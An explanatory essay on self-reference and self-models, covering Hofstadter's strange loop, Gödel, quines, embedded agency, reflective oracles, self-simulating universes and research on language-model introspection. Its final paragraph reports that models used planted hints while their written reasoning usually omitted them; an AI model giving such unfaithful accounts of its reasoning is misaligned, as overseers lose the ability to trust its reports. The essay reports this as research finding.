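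Hofstadter does not think a camera in this position has a self. It passes on patterns of light, and nothing in it stands for a camera or a screen. A brain also receives images, but it sorts them into what he calls symbols, lasting mental structures that stand for things in the world, such as a friend or a city. One symbol stands for the person whose brain it is. The person acts, sees what happens and revises that symbol, and the revised symbol affects what the person does next. Hofstadter thinks this cycle produces the "I".

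Hofstadter calls it a strange loop, and Landsman's (2007) review of *I Am a Strange Loop* quotes his definition of the term as a "level-crossing feedback loop". The model for it is Gödel's theorem of 1931. Russell and A. N. Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* had set out a formal system for proving statements about numbers. Gödel gave every formula and proof in the system a code number, so that a claim that some formula has a proof becomes a claim about numbers, which the system can express. He used this to build a formula that is about numbers on one level and about itself on another. Read through the code, it states that it has no proof in the system.

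Video feedback alone keeps everything on one level, since a picture of a screen is still only a picture. Gödel's formula refers to itself through a code rather than by containing a smaller copy of itself. Similarly, Hofstadter regards the "I", the symbol for oneself, as "a useful shorthand" for an enormous number of tiny events in the brain. It is a summary map, so it does not have to contain a complete map of the brain with another map inside it.

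Landsman points out a gap in Hofstadter's analogy between Gödel's case and the brain. In Gödel's case, the higher level refers back to the lower one, the formal system. In the brain, as Hofstadter describes it, the symbols refer to other symbols and not to neurons, so the loop does not close in the same way.

### How a program prints itself

Unlike a summary, an exact self-description leaves nothing out, but it need not lead to a regress. One example is a quine, a program that prints its own complete text without reading it from outside. Hofstadter named it after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The obvious way to write one, putting the whole program in quotation marks after the command to print, fails because the quoted text would have to include the command, the quotation marks and another copy of the quoted text, and so on without end.

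The following program, in the language Python, avoids this:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a piece of text under the name *s*. That text is a pattern for the whole program with a gap in it, marked `%r`, where the stored text itself belongs. The second line does the rest:

1. It takes the stored text as a set of instructions and begins to copy out the pattern.
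2. At the gap it takes the same text as data and inserts it, with quotation marks around it.
3. It turns `\n` in the pattern into a line break and `%%` into a single `%`, but leaves both as they are in the inserted copy.
4. It prints the result, which is the two lines above.

The quoted text takes up only 21 of the program's 39 characters, not counting the line break, so it cannot contain a copy of the whole program. It does not need to, because the gap and the second line together determine where the missing part goes. Gödel made his formula refer to itself in a similar way, by taking a formula with a gap and filling the gap with that formula's own code number.

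A draughtsman could do the same for the map of England. He would leave a blank rectangle where the map should show itself and write beside it, "Put a reduced copy of this sheet here." This finite sheet would determine every map in Royce's series. But it would only be a recipe for the perfect map, and drawing the map itself would still take infinitely many steps. The quine avoids this problem because its complete copy appears in the output, outside the program, and doesn't have to fit inside the original.

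### Does the loop explain consciousness?

A two-line program can represent itself more accurately than any person does, yet few people would call it conscious. *Going loopy over consciousness*, a review in Physics World, makes this objection using Gödel's formulas, which refer to themselves but are not conscious. The reviewer adds that most of his own conscious thought is not about himself. He thinks people are different because they can form new symbols without limit and so think about anything. This ability lets them think about themselves too, but something can refer to itself without being able to think about anything else.

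Hofstadter has part of an answer, because he too says that the human loop depends on an unlimited stock of symbols. A formula or a quine has no such stock, and it does not perceive or act. He also believes that selves come in degrees, and that a mosquito has a tiny fraction of a human self. But this answer relies mostly on the breadth of human thought, so it is hard to see what the loop adds. Physics World's reviewer complains that Hofstadter moves between the two ideas without settling on either.

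Landsman objects that the book cites no serious laboratory experiment and doesn't try to show how a brain could sustain the loop. Hofstadter replies that neurons are the wrong place to look. We do not explain music by the chemistry of air molecules, and he thinks we should not explain the "I" by the physical structure of the brain. This is reasonable advice about where to start, but he still has to show that brains contain such a loop.

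Hofstadter's boldest answer is that the "I" is an illusion, "a hallucination hallucinated by a hallucination". A hallucination normally needs someone to have it, which would bring back the self he is trying to explain. He avoids this regress of observers inside observers by saying that the hallucination is itself the "I". But if a hallucination is just a mistaken representation, a computer could have one without feeling anything, and if it is something felt, the feeling still has to be explained. Landsman also doubts that "illusion" is the right word for something that exists only at a higher level. Single molecules have no temperature, yet we do not usually call temperature an illusion.

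## Must an agent's model of the world contain itself without end?

An agent's model of the world does not have to contain itself without end. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts towards a goal, such as a person or a robot. It can represent itself roughly, or store an exact description of its own program, without starting a regress like that of Royce's map. But a finite agent cannot hold a complete copy of its own state. Even a very simple self-model can also fail if the agent acts on it.

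In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) survey the problems of an embedded agent, which is part of the world it models, made of the same stuff as that world and smaller than it. They contrast it with AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable and stands outside these environments, so it never has to model itself.

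An embedded agent's world includes its own world-model. To model that world in every detail, the agent would need a self-model as big as itself, and Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent "can't fit inside its own head". They also compare its task to drawing "a map of a territory which includes the map itself". Royce used the same image, but they do not cite him, and there is no clear sign that other researchers on self-modelling agents took the idea from him.

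### Size, regress and reaction

Royce's map combines three obstacles that are easier to deal with separately: the size of an exact self-model, the regress of models inside it, and the agent's reaction to what the model shows.

We can work out how much a self-model can represent by counting, as we did for a map of a finite country. Suppose an agent's memory consists of ten switches, six of which hold its self-model. The agent has 1,024 possible states and the self-model has 64, so each state of the self-model must represent 16 states of the agent on average.

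An exact self-model would have to include a model of itself, which would have to include another, and so on. *Living Together* (2017), an essay on human and machine intelligence, gives this regress as the reason our models of ourselves must be approximate. The conclusion is right for a finite brain, but it doesn't depend on the regress. As with a map of a finite country, there isn't room for even one exact model.

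A map can also be wrong because the thing it describes changes in response to it, which is a separate problem from the regress. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road so as to prove it wrong. Even a map that was just an arrow pointing left or right, with no map inside it, would be false. The photographic negative of a country failed for the same reason, since one point on it had to be the opposite of its own colour.

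Whether the map can be right depends on how the builders react to it. If they never see the map, it can be right. If they follow it, either arrow will be right. The map is bound to be wrong only if they defy it. Royce's map of England doesn't have this problem, because the fields stay as they are whatever the map shows. But an agent is both map-maker and builder, so she can defy her own map, for example by predicting that she will take the bus and then walking to show that she is free.

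### A rough self-model

The simplest remedy is a rough self-model, a summary map of the agent. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, when you plan a drive to a new city, you choose the route in advance but trust your later self to work out the individual steps. Such a model can be as small as the agent likes and need not include a model of itself, so it avoids the problems of size and regress.

The resulting error affects learning as well as prediction. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the world, gives each a probability, and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of one in a thousand, the probability the learner gives to its observations is always at least a thousandth of the probability that hypothesis gives them. This holds even if every hypothesis on the list is false, so the learner cannot predict much worse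 than the best of them.

But other guarantees fail when the truth is not among the learner's hypotheses, and it cannot be if every hypothesis leaves out detail. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the learner's beliefs may then swing back and forth forever. For example, suppose a learner is sure that a coin lands heads either a third or two thirds of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and each tail halves them. Over time the learner will become almost certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and will never settle.

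*Living Together* suggests that some errors in a self-model are useful. If your self-model included everything your actions depend on, its only prediction about what you will do would be "it depends", which wouldn't help you plan. The essay suggests it is more useful for the model to represent you as being in control, even though this exaggerates your freedom. But a model could also give the probability that you will do something, which would help you plan without exaggerating your freedom.

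A rough self-model does nothing about reaction. The arrow on the road map was as rough as a map can be.

### Reading one's own program

An agent can also have exact knowledge of its own program. A quine, for example, is a program that prints its own text. More generally, the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that for any computable procedure that works on the text of a program, some program carries out that procedure on its own text. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) uses this theorem to argue that a deterministic system can hold a complete description of itself if it is capable of universal computation, meaning that it can run any program.

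This removes the regress of copies. It also avoids the obstacle of size, but only because a program's text is much smaller than its whole state. While a program runs, its memory also holds what it has observed and what it is working on, which cannot be read from its text alone. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about the world. A small agent might know the exact laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly.

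The same gap opens between an agent's text and its behaviour. The obvious way for a program to find out what it will do is to run itself:

```python
def choose():
    forecast = choose()
    return "right" if forecast == "left" else "left"
```

This program never gets past its second line, because making the forecast means starting the program again. It would get stuck even if its last line followed the forecast instead of contradicting it. If a run takes *T* steps and contains a complete run of the same program plus at least one other step, then *T* is at least *T* + 1, which no finite number satisfies. The finite text avoids an endless series of copies, but executing it requires an endless series of runs. This regress is vicious, because no run can continue until the one inside it finishes.

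Two programs can get stuck in the same way when each runs the other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player is a program that runs the other to predict its choice, neither ever chooses.

An agent could reason about its program instead of running it, but then it may face the obstacle of reaction. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent knows its own program and looks for proofs of what it would get by taking each bill. If it proves that it would get more by taking the $5, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

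If the agent found a proof of the statement "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0," it would take the $5, and the statement would then be true. The first half would be true because the bill is worth $5. The second half would be true because the agent would not take the $10, and standard logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of the statement would make it true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, so its foolish model of the choice is true because the agent follows it.

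### Can a universe simulate itself?

A program can simulate its own run if it simulates only part of it. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) uses Kleene's theorem to ask whether a universe could contain a computer that simulates all of it, including the computer itself. He assumes that a program could calculate how the universe develops, and that the universe contains a computer that can run any program and add memory as needed. He does not claim that our universe meets these conditions.

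Let *g*(*t*, *w*, *n*) be the state of the universe after *t* steps if the computer starts with program *n* and everything else starts in state *w*. For a fixed *t*, Wolpert needs a program *n*\* that takes *w* and outputs

*g*(*t*, *w*, *n*\*).

Because *g* is computable, Kleene's theorem guarantees that *n*\* exists, even though it looks circular for a program to calculate the future of a universe that contains it. The program finishes because it has to simulate only the first *t* steps.

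Wolpert also proves that the simulation must finish after the moment it simulates. If the computer had its answer by step *t* and kept it, its contents at step *t* would be a complete record of the universe at that step. The record would have to include itself as well as the state of everything else, so it would be longer than itself, which is impossible. A computer that finishes later avoids this problem because it can use more memory by then than it did at step *t*.

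In one of Wolpert's examples of this delay, a laptop saves the starting state of its surroundings and then only counts until step *t*. After that, it calculates what the surroundings were like at step *t* and adds a note of what its own memory contained then. Wolpert considers this mild cheating, so he also describes a computer that calculates all the time. It produces one complete state of the universe after another, each for a moment that has already passed.

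*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that an exact simulation from within is impossible, because each simulated computer would also have to simulate the universe and itself, without end. This argument fails because of the delay. At step *t* the simulated computer has not finished simulating step *t*, so the simulation need not contain a finished copy of itself. Each simulation finishes later than the moment it simulates, and Wolpert counts time in whole steps, so only finitely many finished simulations can be nested at any moment, although he writes of an infinite regress of nested copies of us.

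The 2022 paper also holds that nobody inside the universe could predict the universe's future exactly. Wolpert's proof supports this only for a computer that keeps its forecast until the moment being forecast. A computer that erased its forecast before then would not need to fit the forecast into the state it was forecasting. But the kind of simulation Wolpert describes always comes too late to help an agent decide what to do.

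### An oracle that sometimes tosses a coin

Fallenstein and colleagues deal with reaction using a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult it. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

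A program can play the part of the road builders by contradicting the oracle. It asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

| Suppose the program outputs 1 with probability | The oracle answers | The program then outputs 1 with probability |
|---|---|---|
| more than ½ | yes | 0 |
| less than ½ | no | 1 |
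| exactly ½ | yes or no, at random | ½, if the oracle answers yes half the time |

The first two rows lead to contradictions, so the probability must be exactly one half, and the oracle has to answer as if by tossing a fair coin. Such a solution exists for this program because the chance that it outputs 1 falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the chance of a yes rises from 0 to 1, so it must pass through one half. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can do this for all such programs at once.

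The oracle also lets an agent choose without running itself. Suppose action 0 brings $20 and action 1 brings $15, and the agent values these outcomes at 1 and 0.75. It describes a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2, or 0.375, and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than one half. The oracle answers no, so the agent takes action 0. The same method works when the outcome depends on other agents who use the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues show that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only her own strategy. In the game of heads and tails, each player chooses heads half the time.

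Under this solution, a forecast only has to give the right odds to count as correct. The oracle can therefore forecast the defiant program correctly without predicting whether its next output will be 0 or 1. No better forecast is possible, because the program would make any definite prediction false.

The greater limitation is that no ordinary computer could serve as the oracle. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents built on it need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. Although the oracle solves the problem of reaction, an embedded agent is too small to meet these requirements.

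### What later work achieves

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that an ordinary program can approximate a reflective oracle and strategies based on it. The approximations eventually come as close as you like to the right answer, but you can't tell at any stage how close they are. An agent that has to act by a deadline would therefore not know how far to trust its current approximation. The result does establish that players can hold consistent beliefs about one another. The set of strategies the players consider includes every computable strategy and the best responses to their own beliefs about that set.

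Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses the oracle to build an ideal predictor whose hypotheses can refer to the predictor's own forecasts. Suppose that in a sequence of 0s and 1s every second digit repeats the one before it, while the other digits follow no computable rule. One hypothesis can be "copy the last digit at even positions, and elsewhere forecast whatever the predictor forecasts". In total, the predictor can do worse than this hypothesis by only a limited amount. The two make the same forecast at odd positions, so the whole shortfall comes from the even positions. Because the shortfall is limited, the predictor must learn to copy there. The usual predictor of this kind, without the oracle, can fail to learn this pattern. Here a model that refers to itself improves prediction without causing a regress.

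*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe with the agent in it, and the agent begins uncertain about both itself and everything else. When two such agents meet, each has to predict what the other predicts about it, and so on without end. Reflective oracles allow all these predictions to agree.

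Predicting itself can also change what an agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Classical game theory recommends betrayal even against an exact copy of oneself. An agent of the kind that Meulemans and colleagues describe treats its own choice as evidence about what its copy will choose, so it can cooperate. Whether this is rational is disputed, because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's. The version of the agent that considers every computable universe depends on a reflective oracle, so nobody could build it, and it serves as an ideal to compare real agents with.

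### How much do language models know of their own states?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, talk fluently about themselves, but this is poor evidence that they have an accurate self-model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the usual design for such systems, because it learned to say so in training. A model that works out its state by reading its own earlier answers isn't introspecting either, since any outsider could do the same.

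Experimenters can rule out this second explanation by changing a model's internal state directly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes an experiment that alters a model's hidden states, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer, while keeping the text it reads the same. If the model's report about itself changes, the text cannot be the reason. The study found evidence that the altered states did affect the reports, so some information about the model's state reaches its answers. A thermometer's reading also carries information about its own state, so the study also looked for signs that the model represents its state before reporting it. It concluded that the model does so in a functional sense.

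Other evidence is less favourable, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall results "mixed". In one experiment, researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and the results suggested that it had information about itself that its behaviour alone would not reveal. In another, researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

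Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, compare current models with a demanding ideal, a program based on Kleene's theorem that simulates its own source code. They find only "quasi-introspection" and no evidence that the models have complete access to themselves. To meet the ideal, a model would need a usable description of its own parameters, the numbers fixed in training, though not necessarily a literal copy of every one.

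Models also give unreliable accounts of how they reach their answers. When experimenters planted hints in a question, the models used the hints, but their written reasoning usually didn't mention them. In classic psychology experiments that the survey mentions, people likewise gave confident reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.
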